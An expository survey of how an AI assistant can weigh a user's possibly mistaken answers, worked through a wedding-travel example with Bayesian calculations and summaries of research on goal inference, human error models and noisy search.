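Every explanation has a probability below one third. The most likely one is that the agent is wrong, for example because the family party is on Sunday evening. This explanation started at only 3%, but it gained probability because someone going to a Sunday party would nearly always say "Sunday", while someone going to a Saturday ceremony rarely would.

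Further evidence helps only if it is more likely under some explanations than others. Suppose the assistant finds that she has booked a hotel in the wedding town for Friday and Saturday nights. The chance of that booking might be 50% if she slipped or misread the question, 5% if she thinks the wedding is on Sunday or is going only to a Sunday party, and 10% if she has changed her mind, because she may not have cancelled yet. Multiplying these figures by the shares in the table and rescaling gives 58% for a misreading and 23% for a slip. The chance that she really wants to arrive on Sunday falls from 49% to 15%.

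Other evidence would support other explanations. An invitation to a party on Sunday evening would suggest that the agent had misjudged the goal. If the invitation to the ceremony says Saturday, a message to a friend about "the ceremony on Sunday" would suggest that she has the date wrong. A note to her sister declining the ceremony would suggest a change of mind. An automatic reminder copied from her calendar would add nothing, because the assistant had already used the calendar to reach its 5%.

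### Leaving out the agent's own mistakes

Without the last row of the table, the assistant never considers that it might have misjudged the goal. The other four rows add up to 0.0655, and her own mistakes account for 0.0475 of that. The chance that she made a mistake rises from 51% to 73%, although the assistant has learned nothing new about her. If the assistant also ignores the possibility that she changed her mind, the figure becomes 100%. When a model omits an explanation, that explanation's probability goes to the ones that remain, which in most simple models are the user's errors. An agent that records a correct answer as a mistake will also trust the user's next answer less.

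*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* describes a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup to a table by watching demonstrations. The robot can consider only three things that people might care about: moving efficiently, staying close to the table, and staying away from a laptop. It also estimates β, a measure of how closely the demonstration follows whatever the person cares about. A β of zero means that the person is moving at random.

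The researchers gave the robot a flawless simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a goal that was not on its list. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over every goal it could represent and put most of the weight on the lowest values of β. Taken literally, a low β means that the demonstrator is acting almost at random, but the researchers more sensibly read it as a sign that the robot doesn't understand what it is seeing. They suggest that a robot working with someone could then stop and ask, while in other settings it might ignore the input and carry on. For the travel assistant, carrying on would mean booking Friday regardless.

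The warning sign can also fail to appear. Twelve people demonstrated, from a different starting position, how to keep the cup away from their bodies, and some of their movements happened to avoid the laptop as well. For one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The travel assistant could make the same kind of mistake. If the user is also flying home on Sunday, a misreading will fit her answer so well that the assistant may never think of a party.

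As a simple precaution, the assistant can keep some probability for "none of the above". Suppose it reserves 3% for this and assumes that, if none of the named explanations is right, she is equally likely to answer with any of ten days. If she answers "Wednesday the 16th", which has a probability of only 1 in 1,000 under all the named explanations together, "none of the above" rises to 76%. The assistant would then have good reason to ask an open question instead of correcting her. The precaution makes much less difference if she answers "Sunday", because the named explanations already account for that answer fairly well.

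### Misheard answers in spoken dialogue systems

Designers of telephone systems that book flights or look up names had to deal with unreliable answers long before language models, because the speech recogniser, which turns sound into words, made errors. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, describes these errors as ubiquitous and impossible to detect reliably, so any transcript of what the caller said may be wrong.

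A speech recogniser can return several guesses with a score for each. A simple system keeps only the best guess, while a belief-tracking system keeps a probability for every possible goal and updates them all after each reply. Suppose a caller names a city and the recogniser scores Boston 0.5, Austin 0.4 and Houston 0.1. The system asks again and gets Boston 0.1, Austin 0.4 and Houston 0.5. If the three cities were equally likely at the start and the two sets of errors are unrelated, multiplying each city's scores gives 0.05, 0.16 and 0.05. Austin now has a probability of 62%, although it was never the best guess. The simple system would have recorded Boston and then Houston, with no reason to consider Austin.

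The mathematical framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes an agent that must act without seeing the true state of things, which in this case includes the caller's goal. Leaving out the effect of the system's own actions, the update after each reply is

new belief(goal) ∝ P(what the system heard | goal) × Σ P(goal | earlier goal) × old belief(earlier goal)

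The sum covers every goal the caller might have had a moment ago, which allows for a change of mind between replies, as the 2% in the table does for the wedding. If the designer sets the chance of a change to zero, old evidence keeps its full weight, and a caller who has changed plans must contradict the system several times before its estimate changes.

Williams reports that early work on "toy" dialogue systems confirmed the benefits of the approach. Larger systems were harder to build. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) credit the framework with making systems more robust to recognition errors in noisy places, but note that exact calculation is intractable. A flight-booking system with 1,000 departure airports, 1,000 destinations and 365 dates already has 365 million possible user goals. Practical systems have to approximate, for instance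 by tracking the airports and the date separately.

This method only partly applies to the wedding example. A speech recogniser makes its errors after the caller has spoken, so engineers can measure them by comparing its output with a transcript. If the user typed "Sunday" because she misread the question, the assistant received what she sent, and a transcript would show no error.

### Inferring a goal from mistaken behaviour

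*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with mistakes that people make themselves. A program watches a player in a maze and works out which of three gems the player wants. Locked doors block some of the gems, and each key works only once. Players who don't think far enough ahead may have to turn back for another key, or may waste a key and put the gem permanently out of reach.

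The program assumes that players plan a limited number of steps, act, and then plan again. It keeps a weighted list of possible goals and plans for reaching them. After each move, it extends the plans and reduces the weight of those that don't fit the move. The researchers compared it with a standard method that treats players as Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better moves more often and make most of their errors when the options are close in value. That method attributes a player's turning back to random error, so it can still favour the wrong gem afterwards.

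In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals of players on ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.51 for the standard method. Eight people is a small sample, but Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, found a similar correlation of 0.87 with 18 people and a revised program.

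One of their examples resembles the wedding case. A player heading for the red gem uses a key on the first door and can no longer open the second. The standard method lowers its estimate of how likely it is that the player wants the red gem, because the player can no longer reach it. People do the opposite, since using the key there makes sense only for someone who wants that gem and hasn't thought ahead. Similarly, a Sunday flight would make her miss the ceremony, but choosing one doesn't prove that she wants to.

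Alanqary and colleagues also separated mistakes in the goal, the plan and the action. In their second experiment, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When one player built "paer", the 27 participants recognised a misspelling of "pear", and the full program also inferred "pear". The standard method ranked "reap" higher because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Over all the examples, the full program had a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgments, though simpler programs did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including small slips in the maze.

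People could often infer the goal without knowing what kind of mistake they had seen. Afterwards, 81% of participants said they had noticed a mistake in the maze and 70% in the word task, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. An agent may likewise be able to tell that she wants to be at the ceremony without knowing whether she made a slip or misread the question. It needs to know which mainly to decide what to say to her next.

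These studies used actions alone. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) added spoken instructions. In one puzzle, the player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the assistant works this out and fetches both. Across 30 puzzles, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it had only the instructions and 0.31 when it had only the actions. A hundred people who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67.

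The result supports weighing what a person says together with what else the agent knows. It doesn't show that the method can handle an answer like "Sunday the 13th", because the instructions were vague or incomplete rather than false, and the assistant assumes that people mention steps from a plan they really have in mind. To handle false instructions, the method would need to include the kinds of mistake that Alanqary and colleagues modelled.

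Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against letting the assistant treat its own behaviour as evidence. It may notice that it hasn't moved and infer that the person must want something that requires no help. Their program therefore learns only from the person's actions and words. If the travel assistant has put a Friday flight on hold by itself, or created a calendar entry from its own guess, neither is evidence of what she wants.

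### Can language models do the calculation?

Most current assistants rely on the language model to infer what the user wants from the conversation in its context, without an explicit calculation. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that this often produces beliefs that are inconsistent with the answers already given. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely.

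Models still don't update their beliefs reliably. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing strategic games could update roughly as Bayes' rule requires in early rounds but got worse as the interaction went on. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models chose scientific experiments and revised their beliefs after each result. Errors in updating reduced every tested model's final success rate by at least 30% compared with an exact calculation. Neither test involved a user's answers, so the size of the loss may not carry over to an assistant booking travel.

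Alternatively, the model can supply the inputs and ordinary code can combine them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a version of this in which a language model proposes and scores the possible intents. They ask it for an explicit score because the probabilities that a model assigns to words often shift with irrelevant features such as typos and text length. That would be a particular problem here, where the agent may be trying to decide whether the answer is a typo.

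## Estimating how reliable a person's answers are

The wedding calculations used made-up error rates. A real assistant has to estimate them, and it first needs some idea of which questions people tend to get wrong.

### Do people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake?

The simplest model gives a person the same chance of a mistake on every question, whether it concerns the wedding or an aisle seat. The main alternative is the Boltzmann-rational model, which puts the chance of choosing A over B at

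P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

As β grows, mistakes become rarer. With β = 1, a person picks the better option 88% of the time if it is better by 2 units, but only 55% of the time if it is better by 0.2. Mistakes are common only when the options are close in value. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) think this property probably explains the success of the model, which they call the dominant one in the safety training of language models. The property also fits the man in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, who wavered only over borderline bets.

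A surprising answer has very different effects in the two models. Suppose again that, before she says she wants to arrive on Sunday, the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that she does, and that a wrong booking would be equally bad for her whichever day she wants.

| Cost of a wrong booking | Chance of a mistake, constant rate | Belief in "Sunday" afterwards | Chance of a mistake, Boltzmann with β = 1 | Belief in "Sunday" afterwards |
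|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 6% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 12% | 28% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 0.7% | 89% |

With a constant error rate, the assistant ends up at 50% however much is at stake. With the Boltzmann model, it trusts the answer more as the stakes rise, because the model assumes that people rarely get important questions wrong. The model also makes obedience look low-risk. At β = 1, an agent that followed every answer would expect to lose at most 0.28 units per question, however large the stakes. With a constant 5% error rate, it would expect to lose 5% of whatever was at stake, which is a large loss for something as important as a wedding.

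The better model depends on the kind of mistake. The Boltzmann model suits someone choosing between two similar hotels. It suits misreadings and false beliefs much less well, since a user who cares about the wedding can still have the wrong date in mind. Paying participants hardly reduced misreadings in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments.

A sensible compromise is to use the Boltzmann model but assume that a few answers are random whatever the stakes. If 2% are random, half of those will be wrong, so the chance of a mistake never falls below 1%. The assistant's belief in "Sunday" then can't rise above 84%, however much the wedding matters to her.

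A person's attention also varies. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of several. The proof concerns groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to one person who is careful on some days and distracted on others. Suppose she answers with β = 2 half the time and at random the other half. She will choose correctly 69% of the time when the options differ by 1 unit. An agent that fits a single β to those answers will expect her to choose correctly 92% of the time when the options differ by 3 units, but she will do so only 75% of the time. The agent will therefore be overconfident in her answers when a wrong answer does more harm.

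### Ways to estimate the error rate

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to ask questions whose answers the agent already knows, as crowdsourcing projects do when they mix test questions in with real ones. Suppose people in general get 5% of answers wrong, and the agent counts this as if it had already seen the user make one mistake in 20 answers. If the user then gets two out of ten test questions wrong, the estimated error rate becomes three in 30, or 10%.

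Estimating someone's error rate reliably takes many test questions. A person with an error rate of 10% still has a 4% chance of answering 30 in a row correctly, and few people would answer 30 test questions to book a flight. Test questions also tend to be about facts, and someone who is careful with their passport number may be careless when answering questions about hotels. The assistant could instead count how often the user has later corrected their own answers, for example by changing a booking, though this leaves out mistakes the user never noticed.

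Asking a person the same question more than once makes it possible to estimate her error rate without knowing the correct answer. If she gets a two-option question wrong with probability e each time, independently, two of her answers to it will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Loomes and Pogrebna's participants contradicted themselves about 8.5% of the time when choosing again between the same two bets, which gives an e of roughly 4.4%. But this method misses persistent errors, so a user who misremembers a wedding date and gives the same wrong date every time would appear to have an error rate of zero.

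When several people answer the same questions, their agreement can show how accurate each of them is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat answer many yes-or-no questions, do better than chance, and make their mistakes independently. Ann and Ben agree 86% of the time, Ann and Cat 68%, and Ben and Cat 66%. Cat is probably the least accurate, since she disagrees with Ann and Ben more often than they disagree with each other.

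To get exact figures, rescale each person's accuracy p to a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two people then agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2, so the three pairs have products of 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. Ann's score is

a = √(0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32) = 0.9

which means that she is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for Ben and 70% for Cat.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which allows more than two possible answers and a separate rate for each kind of mistake. It can start by taking the majority answer to each question and counting how often each person disagrees with it. It then estimates the right answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate people, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

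An assistant could use this approach to check the date of the wedding, treating the user, her sister and the invitation as three sources. It doesn't help much in finding out which hotel she would like, because only her own answer counts. It also fails when sources share a mistake. If she entered the date in her calendar herself, the calendar and her answer may agree on the wrong date.

Freedman and colleagues give a procedure for estimating β from P, the share of occasions on which a person picks the worse of two options:

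β = ln(1/P − 1) / difference in value

Someone who picks the worse option 12% of the time when the two options differ in value by 2 has a β of about 1. If the agent doesn't know the difference in value, it can still compare people who have judged the same pair. If one person picks the worse option 12% of the time and another does so 27% of the time, the second person's β is about half the first's.

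They tested the procedure with β values of 0.01 and 1 for two simulated "teachers", their term for anyone who answers the agent's questions. After rescaling the estimates so that the larger was 1, they found a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations. They call this accurate, and it is good enough to tell a careful teacher from a nearly random one, but the typical error is about 0.25, which is large next to a true value of 0.01. The agent also has to know already which option is better, so this is another test with known answers.

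### The most reliable person is not always the best one to ask

When several people could answer a question, the one who makes the fewest mistakes is often not the best one to ask, as Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. If a person never errs, their choice between two options shows only which is better, because they would choose the same one whether it was slightly better or far better. People who sometimes err pick the worse one more often when the two are close, so their mistakes also show how big the gap is.

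Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the size of the gap in value between kinds of paper matters. A program recommends AI conferences to a PhD student, and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant to her. At one conference, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% about theory. At another, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks. If a theory paper is worth 1 to her, a benchmark paper 5 and an application paper 8, the first conference has the higher average value per paper, 6.6 to 5.6. If an application paper is worth only 6, the second conference has the higher average, 5.2 to 5.0.

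A nearly perfect professor prefers application papers to benchmark papers in both cases, so that comparison can't distinguish them. A professor with β = 1 would prefer application papers 95% of the time in one case and 73% in the other, and a couple of dozen answers would usually be enough to tell the cases apart. But answers that are too noisy are useless. The noisy professor in the example, with β = 0.01, would prefer application papers 50.75% of the time in one case and 50.25% in the other. Telling those apart with 95% reliability would take about 100,000 answers.

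Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with 21 simulated teachers, whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The teachers compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. For each question, the program picked the teacher whose answer should improve its estimate the most. Over 100 questions, it learned the value of each feature more accurately than a program that always picked the most reliable teacher. It favoured reliable teachers early on, to learn which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later, to learn by how much. The program was given every teacher's β in advance, and all the teachers had the same tastes, so real groups of people would be harder to learn from.

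Freedman and colleagues removed the separation between learning and acting, so their program could recommend a conference or question a professor at any point. It also planned several steps ahead. In 20 versions of the conference problem, it learned the relevance scores more accurately when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

A travel assistant usually has only one person to ask, but it can still learn from her inconsistent answers. If she sometimes picks the Friday night flight and sometimes the early Saturday one, she probably doesn't care much which she takes. This inference assumes that she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. If she instead gets 5% of answers wrong however close the options are, an agent that assumes β = 1 will conclude that every pair of options differs by about 2.9 units, whether it is asking about the ceremony or the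 in-flight meal.

### When the error model is wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much an accurate model of a person's biases helps in inferring what they value. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and had a program use up to 30 of each person's actions to infer what that person valued. When the program knew the exact bias, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. This happened at at least some strengths of every type of bias they tried, except one based on loss aversion.

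A biased person's behavior can reveal more about their values than an unbiased person's. In one driving simulation, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not speed matters much to him. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if he cares a lot about speed, and otherwise merges. The program had to work out which of four possible sets of values the driver had. Watching the short-sighted driver gave it about half the information it needed, while watching the far-sighted one gave it almost none.

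When the program wrongly assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational, it did worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. The program infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

A roughly correct model of a person's bias often gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour. This was true when the type of bias was known but not its strength, and when the model used the wrong version of short-sightedness. That is encouraging for a travel assistant, which might know that its user underestimates how tired she will be after a dawn flight, but not by how much. However, the people were all simulated, and each had only one simple bias.

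Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in theory, a small error in a program's model of how a person behaves can make its estimate of what the person values badly wrong. They consider a person who can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they construct a true pattern of behaviour that is almost identical to the assumed one in every situation and makes the observed actions the most likely ones. Yet the program's estimate has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

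The construction works by placing the small differences exactly on the actions that the program happened to see. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such an inconvenient way, and under a further condition Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring limit:

average squared error in the estimated values ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the model and the behaviour

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving it halves the limit on the error. The value of c is larger when behaviour responds more clearly to what the person values.

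The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the person's values. Roughly, if making chocolate more appealing has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate even more appealing can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. A constant error rate also violates it, because the probability of each answer jumps when the person's favourite changes and stays flat otherwise.

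Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The program had to infer where the landing pad was, and its estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards one that imitated the ten people. This is good evidence that more accurate models of people help in practice, although it covers only one game and a single model of all ten players.

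An agent can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts. Similarly, a user may choose a dawn flight because it is first on the list and she didn't scroll down, and an assistant may conclude that she likes leaving early.

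The study used simulated grids containing lava to compare five kinds of mismatch between the options a person has and those a robot assumes she has. In all five, the typical mismatch did no harm. On average, however, the worst kind did about nine times as much harm as the next worst (2.06 against 0.23). In this kind, the best option is one the robot wrongly assumes the person has, and the robot also overlooks some of her real options. For example, a person might have only two bad routes and take the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes that she turned down several much better routes, it will infer that she likes lava.

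They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this reversal less likely, though it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts. A travel assistant has an advantage because it can record exactly which flights it showed. It still doesn't know which ones she read, so it should keep the list short.

### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from mistakes?

All of these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that such assumptions are unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour.

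Suppose the user books a Friday flight to the wedding. She may want to be at the ceremony and plan well. She may want to miss it and always act against her own wants. Or she may want nothing and book Friday flights out of habit. Any set of wants can fit any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how she plans. More observation doesn't help, because all three explanations would still fit even if the observer could predict her every action in every situation.

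Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot easily rule out the second and third explanations by choosing the simplest one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The habit explanation is close to the simplest possible, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complex because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

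Critics of this last argument point out that a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If so, the habit explanation has to contain it, and is slightly longer as a result. They add that the same argument would apply to physics. "Whatever happened was bound to happen" could replace any set of laws and starting conditions, yet few people think this makes simplicity a bad guide to the laws of nature.

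The critics have a good point about the habit explanation, since Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. The perverse explanation is a bigger problem, because it is about as simple as the sensible one whatever the shortest program turns out to be. Physics also has theories that always make the same predictions, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that they are equally good for prediction, so nobody has to choose between them. An assistant does have to choose, because it should get the user to the ceremony under one explanation and keep her away under the other. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to people in order to predict them and doing so in order to satisfy them.

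Asking a person what she wants doesn't avoid the problem of inferring it from her behaviour, because her answers are behaviour too. Someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would also give the opposite answer to the true one. Choice-blindness experiments suggest that the reasons people give are no more reliable.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the decision-maker might help reveal the motive behind a choice. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in, although Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what each variable stood for could read her code to find out which it was, but nobody can yet read a person's brain that way.

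In practice, people often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An agent needs such assumptions too. For example, it can fairly safely assume that someone who asks for travel to her sister's wedding wants to be there, and that her answers are honest attempts to say what she wants.

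In other cases, it is less clear whether the user is making a mistake. A user may always book the cheapest dawn flight and then complain about it. She may think the saving is worth a bad morning, or she may keep forgetting how bad the mornings are. Her bookings and complaints fit both explanations, so the assistant's estimate of her error rate will depend partly on which one its designers found more plausible.

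## Repeating a question: which errors average out and which do not

An agent that doubts an answer can simply ask again. This works well if each answer has its own separate chance of going wrong, as with typing errors. Suppose a user gets a two-option question wrong 20% of the time, and the agent asks it three times and follows the majority. The majority is wrong if she makes two or three mistakes, which has a probability of

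3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. With five answers the figure is 5.8%, and with 13 it is 0.7%.

The chance that the majority answer is wrong also depends on how the answers split. Three identical answers are wrong only 1.5% of the time (0.008 / 0.52). If they split two to one, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single answer, because the odd one out cancels one of the other two. So if she is choosing between two days and says "Friday", "Sunday" and "Friday", the agent should be no more confident in Friday than if it had asked once and she had said "Friday".

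In general, if each answer is wrong with probability γ, and the agent will tolerate a wrong majority with probability δ, it needs at most about

m = ln(1/δ) / (2 × (0.5 − γ)²)

answers. Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S²*, use a version of this bound to show that a method designed for truthful answers can cope with mistakes if it repeats every question and takes the majority. For δ = 1%, the formula gives 26 answers at an error rate of 20% and about 230 at 40%. It errs on the side of caution, since exact calculation gives 13 and about 130. Either way, the number rises steeply as the answers get closer to coin tosses. At an error rate of 50% no number is enough, and above that, more answers only make the majority more reliably wrong.

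When a question has more than two possible answers, repeating it can still work even if the user is wrong more than half the time, provided the mistakes are spread across the wrong answers. If the user names the right day 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from nine others, each wrong day comes up less than 7% of the time, so the right day will eventually be the most common answer.

### Spreading the questions over a search

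Repeating every question is wasteful when the agent needs to ask several. Suppose it wants to find one flight among 1,024. With truthful answers, ten questions are enough, because each can halve the list. If 20% of answers are wrong, the agent can repeat each question and take the majority answer. To be 99% sure of the result, it needs each majority to be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, which takes 21 answers per question, or 210 in all. If it stops repeating a question once either answer has 11 votes, the average total falls to about 137.

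Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, compares this to sending a message over a noisy line by repeating every symbol. It spends as much effort on a question that hardly matters as on one that decides the search, and a single wrong majority eliminates the right option for good. His alternative never eliminates anything. It gives each option a weight and repeats three steps:

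1. Ask the question that divides the total weight most evenly.
2. Multiply the weight of every option that fits the answer by 1 − β, and of every option that doesn't by β.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

Nowak applies Bayes' rule with an assumed error rate, β, set a little above the true rate so that no single answer counts for too much. If a mistaken answer lowers the weight of the right option, later answers can raise it again.

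Burnashev and Zigangirov showed in 1974 that a similar procedure is close to the best possible for noisy binary search, in which the options have a natural order, such as prices or departure times. Karp and Kleinberg later reached the same result independently. Nowak's version also works for some lists without an order. However, *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) shows that it generally needs more questions than necessary.

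How few questions are possible depends on how much each answer reveals. A truthful yes or no, when both are equally likely, is worth one bit. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give the value of an answer that is wrong with probability p as

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At an error rate of 20% this is 0.28 bits, so a search takes at least three and a half times as many questions as it would with truthful answers. Being sure of the result takes some more. According to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), Burnashev and Zigangirov's procedure finds one of n equally likely options, with a failure rate of δ, in an average of at most

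(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / I(p)

questions. For the 1,024 flights that is 67, about half as many as the majority votes need.

A user won't answer 67 questions to book a flight, so an assistant has to rely heavily on what it already knows. Dereniowski and colleagues show how much this helps. If the agent starts with a probability for each option, the log₂ n in the main part of their formula becomes the entropy of those probabilities, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. Eight equally likely flights have an entropy of 3 bits. If one flight starts at 79% and the others at 3% each, the entropy is 1.3 bits.

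These formulas assume the same error rate for every question, but people waver most over borderline options, as the man in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment did. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* describes a model by Karp and Kleinberg that allows for this. One example is the search for the dose that kills half a population, where the results are harder to read near the true dose. The goal in such cases is a value close to the right one. An agent looking for the earliest departure a user will accept can usually aim for the same, because the user hardly minds whether the departure is slightly before or after her limit.

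### Eight flights and one wrong answer

A search can recover from a wrong answer without repeating every question. In a puzzle by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, one player thinks of a number, the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it, and at most one answer may be a lie. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy that finds the number among eight options in at most six questions.

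Say there are eight flights, one for each combination of direct or connecting, morning or evening, and with or without a checked bag. The user wants the direct morning flight with a bag. The agent asks about each feature in turn, and she answers "direct", "evening" (by mistake) and "with a bag".

The direct evening flight with a bag fits all three answers. Three others each contradict one answer: the connecting evening flight with a bag, the direct morning flight with a bag, and the direct evening flight without one. The remaining four contradict at least two answers, so the agent can rule them out.

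The agent now asks whether she wants one of the two evening flights with a bag. She says no, which rules out the connecting one because it now contradicts two of her answers. Each of the three remaining flights contradicts one answer, so she must have already made her one mistake, and the agent can trust the rest of her answers. It asks whether she wants to leave in the morning, she says yes, and only the right flight remains. If she had said no, a sixth question about the bag would have decided between the other two.

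Five questions can't always identify one of eight options if one answer may be wrong. Over q questions, each option could produce q + 1 different sets of answers, one with no mistakes and q with a single mistake. No two options can share a set, and only 2^q sets are possible. Distinguishing eight options with five questions would therefore take 48 sets, but there are only 32. With six questions it takes 56, and there are 64. The savings over repeating each question are larger in longer searches. For a million options, 25 questions are enough, compared with 20 if all answers are true. Asking each of those 20 questions twice, and a third time to settle the one disagreement, could take 41.

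An agent that knows only an error rate can't rule out an option because two answers contradict it, but Nowak's weights lead it to a similar conclusion. With a 20% error rate, her first three answers give a 51% probability to the direct evening flight with a bag and 13% to each of the three options that contradict one answer. If the agent then asks whether she wants the 51% option and she says no, all four have a probability of 21%.

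In the six-question strategy, the agent asked about the departure time twice. It got the right answer the second time only because the rules allow no more than one mistake. If the person answering had misunderstood the question, she might well have said "evening" again.

### When the same mistake comes back

A persistent error returns whenever the agent repeats the question, so a majority vote can't remove it. The table shows how often the majority is wrong for a user whose overall error rate is 20%. In the middle column, she gets 10% of questions wrong every time, and her other mistakes occur independently each time the agent asks.

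| Number of answers | All mistakes independent | Half of them persistent | All persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 13 | 0.7% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the middle column, the error rate never falls below 10%, however often the agent asks. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because three identical answers are wrong 14% of the time, compared with 1.5% when all mistakes are independent.

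The wedding answer is a case like this. After the user said "Sunday the 13th", the assistant put the chance that she meant it at 49%. Of the probability that she had made a mistake, 20% belonged to a slip, 50% to a misreading and 30% to having the wrong date. Suppose a slip never happens twice, but the other two mistakes always come back. Then a mistaken "Sunday" returns with probability 0.8. If she really wants Sunday, say she repeats it with probability 0.9. Hearing "Sunday" again changes the assistant's belief to

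(0.49 × 0.9) / (0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.8) ≈ 0.52

The second answer rules out a slip but provides almost no other information. An assistant that wrongly treated it as independent would multiply the odds by 18 again and become 94% sure that she wants to arrive after the ceremony. Asking again can therefore be worse than not asking again when the error is persistent and the agent misjudges how much evidence the repeated answer provides.

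On these figures, she would give a different answer only 15% of the time, and the chance that she wants Sunday would then fall to 32%.

### Why people's answers are not independent

Researchers who repeat a survey question to measure its reliability have to assume that respondents think about it afresh each time instead of recalling their earlier answer. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) note in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* that critics have long doubted this assumption, but that there was little evidence on how large the effect of memory is within a single survey.

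*Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) assumes that some respondents judge a repeated question again, while others recall their earlier answer and copy it to save effort or appear consistent. This assumption doesn't establish how common copying is, but even a moderate amount would mislead an agent. Suppose a user has a 20% error rate and copies her first answer half the time. Two of her answers to the same question will differ 16% of the time instead of 32%, so an agent that estimates her error rate from those disagreements will get about 9%.

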